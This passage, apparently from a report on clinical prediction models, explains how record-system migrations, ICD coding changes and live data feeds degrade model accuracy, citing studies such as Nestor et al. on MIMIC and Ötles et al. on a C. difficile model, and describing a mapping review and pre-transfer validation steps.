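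Staff or devices may also record a measurement more often. At Beth Israel Deaconess, one code for mean arterial blood pressure suddenly became more frequent in 2004, four years before the software change. More frequent readings can raise a score even when the patient's condition is the same. Suppose a model uses the highest heart rate of the day, and a patient's readings are independent, with a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 8. The highest of 6 readings will average about 100, and the highest of 24 about 106.

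A new note template can also mislead models that use clinical notes. Before the migration, notes might mention chest pain only when the patient had it. If the new template includes the line "Chest pain: denied" by default, the words "chest pain" appear in almost every note. A model that counts words will then treat patients without chest pain as if they had it. A model that handles negation can still be wrong when a patient has chest pain and the doctor forgets to change the default.

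### From ICD-9 to ICD-10

A change of coding vocabulary can have similar effects even if the hospital keeps its record system. In October 2015, the United States switched from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the code list for diagnoses. Ellis, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems*, examined insurance claims from 2010 to 2017 for more than 18 million privately insured adults and children. They looked for sudden rises or falls at the switch, which changes in people's health are unlikely to explain. According to Finlayson and colleagues' summary, about one in six diagnostic categories immediately rose or fell by at least 20%.

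The average change does not show how much diagnoses differed. *Impact of ICD-10-CM Transition on Mental Health Diagnoses Recording* covers ten health systems with 8 to 9 million members. Recorded schizophrenia and bipolar disorder stayed stable, while psychotic disorders other than schizophrenia fell by almost 40%. That fall ranged from about 30% to about 60% across sites, so a single national correction would not have fitted every site.

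Suppose one of these diagnoses doubles the odds of the outcome in a model. If a patient with a predicted risk of 20% loses the code but still has the illness, the predicted risk drops to 11%. This can happen even when the total number of patients in a category stays the same, because the category can lose some patients and gain as many others. As with the new troponin tests, the switch can also change the outcome that a model predicts.

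### One patient, two predictions

The size of the effect on a single patient depends on which inputs change and how the data feed, the chain of steps that delivers data to the model, handles gaps. In this invented example, a logistic model predicts whether a patient will deteriorate, using heart rate, lactate and age. Each input is standardized, meaning that it gives the number of standard deviations above or below the average in the training data. The model computes

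s = −3 + 0.8 × heart rate + 1.2 × lactate + 0.5 × age,

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

The patient has standardized values of 2 for heart rate, 2 for lactate and 1 for age. The sum is −3 + 1.6 + 2.4 + 0.5 = 1.5, which gives a risk of 82%.

After a migration, heart rate and lactate arrive under codes that the data feed doesn't recognize. The feed treats both as missing and fills in the training average, which is 0 on the standardized scale. The sum is now −3 + 0.5 = −2.5, and the predicted risk is 8%. No error message appears, because an average heart rate is a valid value.

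The table adds three variations. The last assumes that lactate averaged 18 milligrams per deciliter in the training data, with a standard deviation of 9, and that this patient's value of 36 now arrives as 4 millimoles per liter.

| What reaches the model | Sum | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| All three values, correctly | 1.5 | 82% |
| Average in place of heart rate | −0.1 | 48% |
| Average in place of lactate | −0.9 | 29% |
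| Average in place of both | −2.5 | 8% |
| Lactate in the wrong unit | −2.8 | 6% |

One of the people who led the Ontario migration said, "I'm always more worried about inaccurate data than missing data." A doctor can see that a field is blank, but if the feed to a model fills blanks with averages, the model receives inaccurate data in place of missing data.

The same fault affects every other patient on the ward. With heart rate and lactate fixed at the average, the model's scores vary only with age. If the hospital's decision threshold is 20%, a patient would have to be more than three standard deviations older than average to trigger an alert. In practice, the alerts would stop, and staff might assume that fewer patients were at risk.

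### The mapping review

Finlayson and colleagues recommend that hospitals catch such faults by reviewing the mapping for each model before any new record system goes live, much as hospitals already review the rules behind clinical alerts.

The review starts by listing every input in order of its weight in the model. For a logistic model with standardized inputs, the weights are the sizes of the coefficients, so lactate comes first in the example, then heart rate, then age. For a more complex model, the developers can shuffle one input at a time among patients and measure how far the AUROC falls. If two inputs overlap, shuffling one may have little effect because the model can still use the other, but a migration could remove both. The list should also include the data each input depends on. For example, "number of admissions in the past year" depends on records of old visits that may not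 have been transferred.

The reviewers should next trace each input to its new source, starting at the top of the list. For each input, they should write down the old and new codes, the unit, what the time stamp means, any default, and how far back the history goes. They should then compare data from the two systems for similar groups of patients.

| Possible change | What to compare before and after |
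|---|---|
| New item code | Share of patients with any value |
| One measurement split into several | Readings under every related code, by ward |
| New unit | Median and range |
| Default in place of a recorded value | The most common value and how often it occurs |
| Lost history | Earliest date, and share of patients with a previous diagnosis |
| New meaning of a time stamp | Usual delay between the event and the stored time |
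| New frequency of recording | Readings per patient per day |
| New note template | Common phrases and the share of notes that contain them |

Finally, the hospital should test the inputs on patients whose correct values it can confirm in the old system or with a clinician. It should compare those values with the ones that reach the model, since the screen may show the right heart rate while the feed delivers an average. The comparison should also include the model's final score.

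If a broken mapping causes heart rate and lactate to be replaced with average values, the error won't show up in a patient whose values are exactly average. So the test sample should include patients with very high and very low values, some with long histories, and some who never had lactate measured, to confirm that the feed distinguishes "not measured" from "not found".

A small sample of patients will reveal a code that is wrong for everyone, but will usually miss a rare error. A sample of 20 has only a 2% chance of including an error that affects 1 in 1,000 patients. Mohapatra and colleagues found errors of about that frequency by listing every distinct value in a field, which revealed entries such as "PARSE ERROR". They found rarer errors, about 1 in 10,000, by combining fields. For instance, calculating each patient's age at the next colonoscopy revealed cases in which the language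 model had read a calendar year as an interval.

The review needs clinicians as well as engineers. An engineer can confirm that a code exists and has numbers recorded under it, but may not know that a ward measures glucose by finger stick. Clinicians may also be the first to notice a new note template, which can go into use without the IT department knowing.

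## What happened to models when record systems changed

The best-documented case is the 2008 switch from CareVue to MetaVision at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, which shares its intensive care records with researchers through the MIMIC database. Nestor and colleagues (see the previous section) used these records to measure how much accuracy models lost after the switch. Models that relied on the raw item codes lost a great deal. Most of these models lost far less when experts had matched the old codes to the new ones.

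### Twelve years at one hospital

The study covered 21,877 patients' first stays in intensive care between 2001 and 2012, each at least 36 hours long. The models used the first 24 hours of data to predict whether a patient would die in intensive care (7.4% did) or stay for more than three days (47.1% did).

The researchers compared four types of model. Logistic regression is the type used in the invented example with heart rate and lactate. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. An LSTM is a neural network that reads the data hour by hour. GRU-D is a similar network designed for records with gaps. When a value is missing, it fills in an estimate that starts at the last reading and moves toward the average over time.

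Each model received 181 laboratory results and vital signs, which the researchers prepared in four ways:

- the raw item codes, one input per code;
- the 68 expert groups from the previous section, such as one for white blood cell count that combines three CareVue codes with one from MetaVision;
- groups that software formed from the text labels of the codes;
- 68 mathematical combinations of the raw inputs, from a method called principal component analysis.

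They also tried three training schedules: training once on 2001–2002 data, retraining every year on the previous year's data, and retraining every year on all past data. The table gives results for predicting death under the third schedule. The largest drop is the AUROC in 2003, the first test year, minus the lowest AUROC in any later year.

| Model | Average AUROC, raw codes | Largest drop, raw codes | Average AUROC, expert groups | Largest drop, expert groups |
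|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.07 |

A random forest that started at 0.82 and lost 0.29 would fall to 0.53, barely better than chance. Logistic regression seems to hold up better with raw codes, but it was weak to begin with and had less room to fall. Expert grouping helped every model, but the LSTM still lost 0.13, so a good mapping does not guarantee that a model will keep working.

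The losses were smaller for predicting long stays, at most 0.11 with raw codes and 0.03 with expert groups. The models were never very good at this task, with average AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.69.

The automatic methods did less well than the experts. Principal component analysis gave worse results than the raw codes, perhaps because it can only recombine its inputs, and the inputs from the old system were blank after the switch. The software's groups helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat, but not the random forest or the LSTM.

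GRU-D's accuracy declined faster for patients on Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes, than for those with private insurance. A hospital that checks only the overall AUROC could miss a larger loss in one group.

### Why yearly retraining did not help

Most of the raw-code models did not recover quickly, even though the researchers retrained them every year on all past data. Only GRU-D began to improve, and that took about two years of data from the new system. A hospital that relied on retraining alone could have had a poor model during those two years.

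The study's design suggests why. When a model was first applied to patients recorded in MetaVision, all its training data came from CareVue. The MetaVision codes were blank throughout that data, so the model could not have learned how to use them. The CareVue codes were blank for every new patient. The only other inputs were the patient's sex and race, so the model had little else to use.

A year later, only about one in eight patients in the training data came from MetaVision, and the new heart rate code was blank for the rest. A decision tree splits patients on whichever input best separates those who died from those who survived. Splitting on the new code could improve few predictions overall, so the trees would seldom have used it. Logistic regression has a similar problem, because its training method penalizes large weights and an input that is usually blank rarely gets one.

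The models also had few deaths to learn from, an average of roughly 135 a year among about 1,800 stays. Logistic regression and the random forest received three numbers per hour for each raw code over 24 hours, or about 13,000 numbers per patient in total. Retraining only on the previous year would eventually remove the old codes from the training data, but would leave the model with only about 135 deaths.

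Expert grouping avoids the problem by keeping heart rate as the same input throughout, so what the model learned from CareVue still applies. With this grouping, most models were about as accurate in the first test years as they were when they had ten times as much training data. Splitting the data between two sets of codes therefore seems to have hurt the raw-code models more than a shortage of data did.

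### How mixing the years hides the problem

Most researchers who use MIMIC could not have seen this failure. To protect privacy, the public version shifts each patient's dates by a random amount, to between 2100 and 2200. Nestor and colleagues needed a special agreement to get the real years. Without those years, researchers usually assign patients to training and test sets at random.

A random split puts patients from both record systems into both the training and test sets, so it never tests the model on codes absent from its training data. With raw codes, the random forest had an AUROC of 0.82 under this kind of test. When Nestor and colleagues tested it only on years after its training data, the average AUROC was 0.76. That average includes the good years before the switch, so it understates the drop in the worst years. The standard deviation between years was 0.13.

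With expert groups, the random forest's AUROC was 0.86 on randomly mixed years and 0.85 on later ones, so the random split overstated its later performance only slightly. With the same groups, the LSTM's AUROC was 0.84 on mixed years but 0.77 on later ones. A hospital reading a developer's validation report should therefore ask whether the test patients were treated later than the training patients, even if the inputs are well mapped.

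The random split also shows that the random forest could do well with the raw codes once it had enough patients from each system. The difficulty is in the first years after a migration, when it has too few patients from the new system.

### Matching codes by their labels

Expert grouping takes a lot of work. Two years before Nestor and colleagues' study, Jen Gong, Tristan Naumann and colleagues tested an automatic alternative on the same change of record systems. *Leveraging Text Representations for Clinical Predictive Tasks* (Naumann, 2018) describes the experiment.

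Their software read the text label of each item code and looked for matching concepts in the Unified Medical Language System, a large collection of medical vocabularies. For example, it matched the label "ankle brachial index left" to the concepts "ankle brachial index" and "left". Two codes with different numbers but similar labels could then feed the same input to the model.

The researchers trained logistic regression models on data from one record system and tested them on data from the other. The inputs were counts of each kind of event in a patient's record during the first 24 hours, plus a standard severity score based on age, vital signs and laboratory results. The table shows how well models trained on CareVue predicted which MetaVision patients would stay in intensive care for more than 11.3 days. It excludes patients who died or went home in the 24 hours after the input data ended.

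| Inputs | AUROC on MetaVision | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All CareVue codes | 0.70 | 0.69–0.71 |
| Only codes found in both systems | 0.74 | 0.73–0.75 |
| Shared medical concepts | 0.77 | 0.76–0.78 |

More than half of the improvement came from leaving out codes that the new system did not use. That step requires only a list of the codes the new system will keep, not a medical vocabulary. The rest came from matching labels. In other comparisons, the concepts raised the AUROC by smaller amounts, at least 0.01 for predicting death and at least 0.009 for predicting long stays with a model trained on MetaVision and tested on CareVue.

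Using concepts cost little when the record system stayed the same. The AUROC was at most about 0.008 lower than with the original codes.

The switch was less drastic here than in Nestor and colleagues' study. After removing rare codes, Gong, Naumann and colleagues had 5,875 codes from CareVue and 2,438 from MetaVision, and 2,118 were common to both. The overlap came from laboratory tests, microbiology tests and prescriptions, which the hospital coded in similar ways in both periods. These shared codes and the severity score, which was also available in both periods, help explain why even the model with all the CareVue codes kept an AUROC of 0.70.

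The models counted events and ignored the measured values, so the experiment could not detect unit errors. A blood pressure reading counted as one event whether it was high, low or ten times too large. Naumann also notes that staff could type their own labels in CareVue, and that misspellings and inconsistent abbreviations made matching harder.

### Sepsis models and the change of diagnosis codes

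Beth Israel Deaconess changed its diagnosis codes from ICD-9 to ICD-10 in October 2015, with the rest of the country. In *AI Gone Astray*, part of an investigation with the news outlet STAT, Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022) used the hospital's records from 2008 to 2019 to examine how the change affected sepsis prediction. Their main comparison therefore concerns a change of coding system, not a move to new record software.

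Yang and colleagues built models from the lists of inputs that two companies, Epic and Dascena, had published for their sepsis products. Dascena's list has six vital signs and the patient's age. Epic's has more than 40 inputs, including laboratory results, medications and chronic diseases. The models were replicas of the commercial products, whose code is secret. The researchers trained them on Boston data and could not find an exact equivalent for every input on Epic's list. Their results therefore do not show how well either company's product worked in any hospital. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) covers outside tests of Epic's real tools, none of which had an average AUROC above 0.79.

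For each list, the researchers trained a logistic regression model and a recurrent neural network, which reads the data hour by hour. They trained the models on patients from 2008–2010 and tested them on other patients from those years and on patients from later years. They then removed the nine inputs that depended on diagnosis codes, such as diabetes and heart failure, and retrained the models on Epic's list.

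| Inputs | Model | 2008–10 | 2011–13 | 2014–16 | 2017–19 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's list | Recurrent network | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 | 0.204 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 | 0.080 |
| Epic's list without diagnosis codes | Recurrent network | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 | 0.045 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 | 0.082 |
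| Dascena's list | Recurrent network | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 | 0.016 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.640 | 0.047 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the new codes were a major cause of the decline. The evidence is good for the recurrent network, because its AUROC fell sharply in the period when the codes changed, and removing the codes prevented most of the loss. But the AUROC of logistic regression fell by 0.08 with or without the codes, so they cannot explain its decline.

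Something else must have changed, possibly the recorded onset of sepsis. The study dated onset partly by when doctors ordered antibiotics and took samples to test for infection. Over the years, staff took fewer samples in the first ten hours of intensive care, and the average recorded onset moved from 9 hours after admission to 12. The models were tested on a somewhat different outcome from the one they had learned to predict.

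The diagnosis codes also hurt the recurrent network more than they helped it. When the researchers mixed all the years at random, including the codes raised its AUROC only from 0.783 to 0.787, but in 2017–2019 including them lowered it by 0.146. The codes helped logistic regression more in the mixed-year test, where removing them lowered its AUROC from 0.724 to 0.669.

*Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* (2023) also reports that models predicting heart failure and stroke performed significantly differently before and after October 2015.

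A hospital cannot work out from a fall in AUROC alone how many patients are affected. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022) gives example counts for a sepsis model trained on data from 2008–2010 and used in 2017–2019, with a threshold of 10%. Among 100 intensive care patients, 11 of them with sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than its original performance implied. These figures reflect all the changes over those years, not only the new codes.

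### Steady accuracy and more alerts in Germany

Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, found much steadier results at two German hospitals, a community hospital in Nürtingen and a heart and diabetes center in Bad Oeynhausen. The study reports no change of record system at either hospital, so it shows how models can perform over several years without a known migration.

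The researchers trained separate models at each hospital for sepsis, delirium (sudden confusion) and acute kidney injury, using data up to 2017 in Nürtingen and up to 2018 in Bad Oeynhausen. They then tested the models on each later year through 2021. The AUROC did not change significantly for any condition at either hospital, but alerts became more common in Nürtingen.

| Nürtingen | AUROC, 2018 | AUROC, 2021 | Patients with the condition, 2018 | Patients with the condition, 2021 | Patients with an alert, 2018 | Patients with an alert, 2021 |
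|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury | 0.905 | 0.907 | 14.6% | 17.6% | 22.4% | 26.6% |
| Delirium | 0.976 | 0.962 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 10.8% | 15.4% |
| Sepsis | 0.963 | 0.956 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 11.9% | 17.2% |

Sepsis was no more common in 2021 than in 2018, but the share of patients with a sepsis alert had risen by almost half. The increase began before the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers think alerts probably rose because each patient's record contained more observations. In Bad Oeynhausen, records also grew longer, but alert rates hardly changed.

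Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium in Nürtingen, mainly among patients with higher predicted risks, and slightly for sepsis in Bad Oeynhausen. Calibration for kidney injury stayed stable. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues suggest that the labels may explain the difference, though they did not test this. They identified sepsis and delirium from diagnosis codes assigned at discharge, which depend on coding habits, and kidney injury from criteria based on laboratory results.

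The researchers concluded that the models remained just as useful for decisions, based on net benefit, which counts the patients a model correctly flags and subtracts a penalty for each false alarm. The penalty depends on the threshold. At Nürtingen's sepsis threshold of 2.67%, one correctly flagged patient offsets about 36 false alarms. Five extra false alarms per 100 patients therefore lower net benefit about as much as missing 0.14 cases. That is too little to stand out, but the nurses and doctors who must respond to the extra alerts may well notice them.

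Two features of the study probably make the models look better than they would on a ward. The researchers scored patients at the end of their stay, when the record was complete, so some alerts may have come after doctors had recognized the condition. Most of the authors worked for Dedalus, the company that developed the models.

### How far the Boston results apply

A mapping review should prevent the failure seen with raw codes in Boston. A hospital that does one can expect losses closer to those seen with expert-defined groups. Its losses may still be larger, because Nestor and colleagues had years of data from both systems when they prepared their inputs, while a hospital has to finish its mapping before the new system has any real patients.

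The years before and after 2008 differed in more than software. Among the patients that Gong, Naumann and colleagues studied, 10.7% died in hospital under CareVue and 8.9% under MetaVision. The expert groups help separate the effects of software from other changes, because models using them were tested on the same patients in the same years, but their inputs carried over to the new system. The random forest's largest drop in AUROC was 0.29 with raw codes and 0.06 with expert groups, so the change in codes very likely caused most of the larger drop. The remaining 0.06 could come from new patients, new treatments or flaws in the groups. The German results also suggest that a few years of ordinary change need not reduce the AUROC much.

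It is harder to know whether other hospitals would see similar losses. Nestor, Naumann and Yang all used records from Beth Israel Deaconess. Naumann co-wrote the first two studies, and many of the same patients appear in both, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. A more recent study of mortality models, *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* (2025), also uses this hospital's data.

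*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* (2025) examined shifts in the data for two blood tests at a group of community and academic hospitals. Doctors use one test, BNP, to detect heart failure and the other, D-dimer, to look for blood clots. After these shifts, a model's AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory diseases. The BNP shift also reduced it by 0.26 for patients with nervous system diseases. These results suggest that a migration that maps most inputs correctly but damages one or two could still seriously harm some groups of patients.

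The Boston studies did not test several faults that a mapping review looks for, such as wrong units, default values or lost patient histories. They also relied mainly on AUROC, so the drop of only 0.01 for logistic regression with expert groups does not rule out miscalibration or a misplaced threshold.

### The shortage of tests on live models

None of the models in the Boston studies was being used to guide care. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) notes that most studies of model performance over time use research datasets. Live data can differ because the mapping changes and some information arrives later than a research database indicates.

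The results of moving a model to live use can be hard to interpret, as with a suicide-risk model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Walsh, Johnson and colleagues trained the model on a research database of records from before 2017, then ran it silently on 77,973 patients in 2019 and 2020 (*Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*, 2021). It ran in Epic's record system (*Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning to Predict Risk*, 2022). The AUROC for suicide attempts within 30 days was 0.90 in the research data and 0.80 in live use.

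The predicted risks were also wrong at first, but a difference in how common suicide attempts were could explain that without the new software. About 20% of the patients in the training data had attempted suicide, compared with about one recorded attempt for every 900 live predictions. Walsh and colleagues had expected the problem and used outcomes from the first five months to recalibrate the model. Its calibration was better in the next five. The database, the patients and the frequency of the outcome all differed, so the study was not a before-and-after test of a migration.

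The diagnosis codes used to define the outcome had also changed. Walsh and colleagues read the records of patients with a coded suicide attempt and confirmed more than 90% of the attempts coded under ICD-10, compared with 58% under ICD-9 in their earlier work. As with the new troponin tests, a change in the labels can make a model seem to improve or deteriorate.

Later, the same model suddenly seemed to get much worse. For about a year, one in every 19 patients it flagged went on to have suicidal thoughts or attempt suicide. In February 2021, the figure fell to one in 136. Davis and colleagues traced the drop to a decision to use the model on a much broader group of patients. Among the original group, the figure was still one in 22. If the hospital had installed new record software that month, staff could easily have blamed the software for the drop.

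Very few published studies, if any, have tested the same model before and after a recent move between commercial record systems. *User Experiences of Transitioning From a Homegrown Electronic Health Record* (2024), a study of the VA's migration, describes research on moves between electronic record systems in general as limited. The VA could help fill this gap as its next 26 medical centers switch in 2027. If it kept a model unchanged and the model's scores jumped at each center on the day that center switched, the new system would be the likely cause. The cause of the extra recalls in Grampian was identified in the same way, using staggered software upgrades.

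## Validating a model before it is transferred

A hospital can find most of the faults described so far before a model affects any patient. The procedure below works for both new imaging machines and new record systems. The quick checks come early, so that staff can find a wrong code or an inverted image before anyone spends months collecting diagnoses.

1. State what the model is for and which technology will supply its data.
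2. Compare the inputs from the old and new technology.
3. Replay past cases through the new data feed.
4. Test the model on local patients whose diagnosis is known, separately for each type of machine or data source.
5. Run the model silently on live data.
6. Decide whether to transfer it, using criteria set before the testing began.

Hospitals have no agreed standard for silent runs, in which a model processes live patient data but clinicians don't see its output. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a July 2026 review, concludes that methods for these runs still vary.

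### State the use and the technology

The statement should name the patients, when the model computes its score, the decision that depends on the score, and the machine and software version. An invented example is "flags fluid around the lungs on portable radiographs of adults in intensive care, taken on machine X with software version 2.1, so that the doctor on duty reads those images first". With this in writing, nobody can later cite a good result on fixed radiographs or version 1.9 as proof that the model is ready.

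van Maurik, Doodeman and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Development and Validation of Clinical Prediction Models in Secondary Care Settings*, use the term "targeted validation" for testing a model on the kind of patients it is meant for. They cite a review of cardiovascular risk models in which 23 of 50 studies did not say who those patients were.

In validating a model, the decision it will inform matters as much as the patients it is tested on. Lasko and colleagues describe a 1997 model that predicted which hospital patients with pneumonia would die under usual care. Its developers wanted to identify patients who could safely go home, and assumed that those at low risk in hospital would also be at low risk at home. This was wrong for people with asthma. They tended to survive because doctors sent them straight to intensive care, so the model gave them a low risk. A test of how well the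 model predicts deaths in hospital would not reveal this problem, however many patients it included.

### Compare the inputs

Comparing inputs requires no diagnoses, so a hospital can do it early and on many patients. For a model that uses records, this is the mapping review described earlier. For an imaging model, the hospital compares machine settings, pixel brightness and a sample of the downsized images the model receives.

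Some changes are not noted in a patient's record. For example, van Maurik and colleagues describe a laboratory replacing its Beckman Coulter analyzer with one from Siemens. The normal range for the thyroid hormone FT4 is 7 to 16 pmol/L on the old analyzer and 11 to 21 on the new one, so a result of 18 is high on the first but normal on the second. They recommend involving a clinician or nurse who knows how the hospital records its data. They also suggest asking a clinician to list patients who should be in the dataset, then checking that the software has found them. Comparing averages would not reveal that a whole group of patients is missing.

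The hospital can compare separate samples, such as last year's patients on the old machine and this month's patients on the new one. These samples are easy to obtain, but the two groups of patients may differ as well as the machines. In paired data, each patient has results from both technologies, so differences between patients cannot explain a difference in the results.

Paired data also require fewer patients. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* (Monti, Ambrogi and Sardanelli, 2024) gives the example of comparing a program that is right about fractures 95% of the time with a radiologist who is right 90% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a study needs 870 patients if the two read images from separate groups of equal size, but only 438 if they read the same images. The smaller figure assumes that exactly one of them is right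 in about 14% of patients, as would happen if their errors were unrelated. When a model reads two versions of the same patient's data, its answers will usually differ less often than that. If they differed for 7% of patients, about 220 patients would be enough.

*Comparing the Output of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in Detecting Radiological Signs* tested a tuberculosis model on digital chest X-rays and on smartphone photos of the same X-rays on film. The AUROC was 0.951 for the digital files and 0.937 for the photos. The difference was statistically significant, but the researchers thought it was probably too small to matter to patients. A hospital should therefore decide how large a difference it will accept before it runs the comparison.

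Portable and fixed radiographs of the same patient in the same condition are rare. After a software change, however, the hospital can create matched pairs by processing stored raw exposures with both the old and new versions. During a record system migration, it can run the old and new data feeds in parallel on the same patients for as long as both exist.

### Replay past cases through the new feed

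In a replay, the hospital sends past patients' data through the new feed and compares the model's scores with those from the old feed. This tests the whole data pipeline at once, including unit conversions and the handling of missing values. The most useful result is the number of patients whose scores cross the decision threshold in either direction, because their care would change.

The replay has to start from the original data, because inputs logged by the prediction software have already passed through the old feed and cannot test a new one. Logged inputs are still an easy way to try another model on live data. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals* (Sun, 2022) describes this use at three German hospitals, where the software logged every set of inputs it received. The researchers sent logged inputs from one hospital to models trained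 at the others.

When a hospital migrates to a new record system, past patients' results pass through a conversion program, but future patients' results will come directly from the laboratory and the ward, possibly under other codes. A test on converted records can therefore succeed even when the live feed is broken. Staff can guard against this by entering a few invented patients by hand in a test copy of the new system and tracing their values to the model.

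### Separating the feed from the passage of time

When a model performs worse on live data than on archived data, the cause may be the data feed or a change in the patients and their care. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) found a way to measure the two effects separately. Their model calculates a new score each day for every patient at the University of Michigan's hospital to predict who will catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhea.

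The researchers had trained the model on data from a research archive, which received new entries between a day and a week after staff made them. This was too slow for daily predictions, so they built a live feed with a delay of less than eight hours. They ran the model on this feed from July 2020 to June 2021 without showing its predictions to clinicians. Afterward, they extracted the same patients' data again, this time from the archive.

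| Data | Hospital stays | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive, 2019–20 | 25,341 | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| Archive, 2020–21 | 26,864 | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| Live feed, 2020–21 | 26,864 | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The total gap is the AUROC on the old archived data minus the AUROC on the live data. Adding and subtracting the middle row splits it in two:

gap = (archive 2019–20 − archive 2020–21) + (archive 2020–21 − live 2020–21)

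= (0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767)

= −0.005 + 0.016 = 0.011.

The first bracket measures the effect of time by comparing two years on the same kind of feed, and the second measures the effect of the feed by comparing two feeds for the same patients. The model ranked patients slightly better in the later year but worse on the live feed. Without the second extraction, the hospital would have seen only the combined loss of 0.011 and might have blamed COVID-19.

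The gap was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.033 to 0.056). The interval was wide because even a year at a hospital with more than 1,000 beds produced only 188 infections. The loss attributed to the feed was not significant either, but the researchers calculated their intervals by resampling each dataset independently, and two of the datasets covered the same patients. A paired calculation would probably have given a narrower interval for the effect of the feed. The estimated effect of time also includes any difference caused by using one method to identify hospital patients in the 2019–20 data and another in the live data.

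The Brier score, by contrast, worsened mostly because of the passage of time. It is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for an infection, 0 otherwise), so lower is better. Of the increase of about 0.026, time accounts for 0.023 and the feed for only 0.003, so a perfect feed would not have prevented most of the loss of calibration. Predicting the actual infection rate of 0.7% for every patient would have given a Brier score of about 0.007, better than the model's, although Ötles and colleagues call its calibration fair. They compared each patient's highest daily score with the outcome, which pushes the predictions up, and clinicians should not read these scores as literal risks.

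To find out what was wrong with the feed, the researchers compared all 8,070 yes-or-no inputs between the two feeds. Of these, 77% differed at least once in well over 100,000 patient-days, but only 20% differed on more than 1% of patient-days. The scores from the two feeds had a correlation of 0.9. For 46 patients, the highest scores differed by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 41 of these patients had been in the hospital on many days when the feed failed.

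An input can often differ between the live and archived data yet have little effect on the model. The researchers therefore replaced one group of inputs at a time in the live data from July to December 2020 with the archived values and recomputed the AUROC.

| Inputs replaced with archived values | AUROC | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.769 | |
| Medication history | 0.787 | +0.018 |
| Current medications | 0.774 | +0.005 |
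| Locations within the hospital | 0.772 | +0.003 |
| Laboratory results | 0.768 | −0.001 |
| Previous diagnoses | 0.767 | −0.002 |
| Vital signs | 0.766 | −0.003 |

Medication history was the main problem because the archive was up to a week behind, so the live feed had to fill in the most recent days from other tables. Few people would have guessed this, since a patient's past prescriptions should be the same in every source. The gains in the table do not add up to the total effect of the feed because the groups overlap and the test covered only half the year. The differences of a few thousandths may well be due to chance.

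Ötles and colleagues traced some of the differences to faults in the live feed, such as location codes that the two feeds processed differently. Engineers can correct these faults. Other differences arose because staff change records after the fact. A doctor may revise the end date of a prescription, and the flag that marks a laboratory result as abnormal can arrive up to a day after the result. Archived data contain these later versions, which no live feed can supply in time. Most updates arrive within 30 days of discharge, so a hospital repeating this analysis should wait at least that long before extracting the archived data.

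A hospital usually loses the old feed when the new system goes live and can then no longer make the second comparison, so it should do as much of the replay as possible beforehand. If its sites switch on different dates, it can use those still on the old system to see how the model's performance changes over time without the migration.

### Test on local patients with known diagnoses

The next step is to measure accuracy on local patients, separately for portable and fixed radiographs or for each data source. The hospital must first decide how to establish the correct diagnosis. Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues cite an X-ray study in which the same model had a sensitivity of 69.6% when CT scans defined the correct diagnosis and 82.7% when radiologists' readings of the X-rays did. If the hospital uses CT for its portable radiographs and radiologists' reports for its fixed ones, it could create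 a difference in sensitivity of about 13 percentage points that is not caused by the X-ray machines.

The hospital should also define the outcome as it was defined in training, or at least report results under both definitions. Lasko and colleagues attribute the poor results of Epic's sepsis model in outside evaluations partly to researchers defining sepsis more carefully than the company had.

The hospital can test the model on everyone imaged over some period or on a collection of known cases. Testing on everyone gives a realistic number of false alarms but includes few sick patients. Collecting known cases is much faster, but the cases that are easy to find in an archive tend to be the clear ones, which makes the model look better than it is.

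### How many patients are enough

For a given sensitivity, Monti and colleagues give a formula for the number of sick patients needed to measure it within a chosen margin, with 95% confidence:

sick patients = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / margin².

To estimate a sensitivity near 90% with a margin of 5 percentage points, the hospital needs 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.0025, or 139 patients with the disease after rounding up. If 5% of patients have the disease, it needs 139 / 0.05 = 2,780 radiographs, each from a different patient. It needs this number for both portable and fixed radiographs, or 5,560 in all.

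| Sick patients | Margin for a sensitivity of 90% | Radiographs needed at 5% prevalence | Radiographs needed at 20% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 9.4 points | 780 | 195 |
| 100 | 5.9 points | 2,000 | 500 |
| 139 | 5.0 points | 2,780 | 695 |
| 554 | 2.5 points | 11,080 | 2,770 |

The top row has the same number of cases as the Indiana test of Zech and colleagues' pneumonia model. Halving the margin takes four times as many patients.

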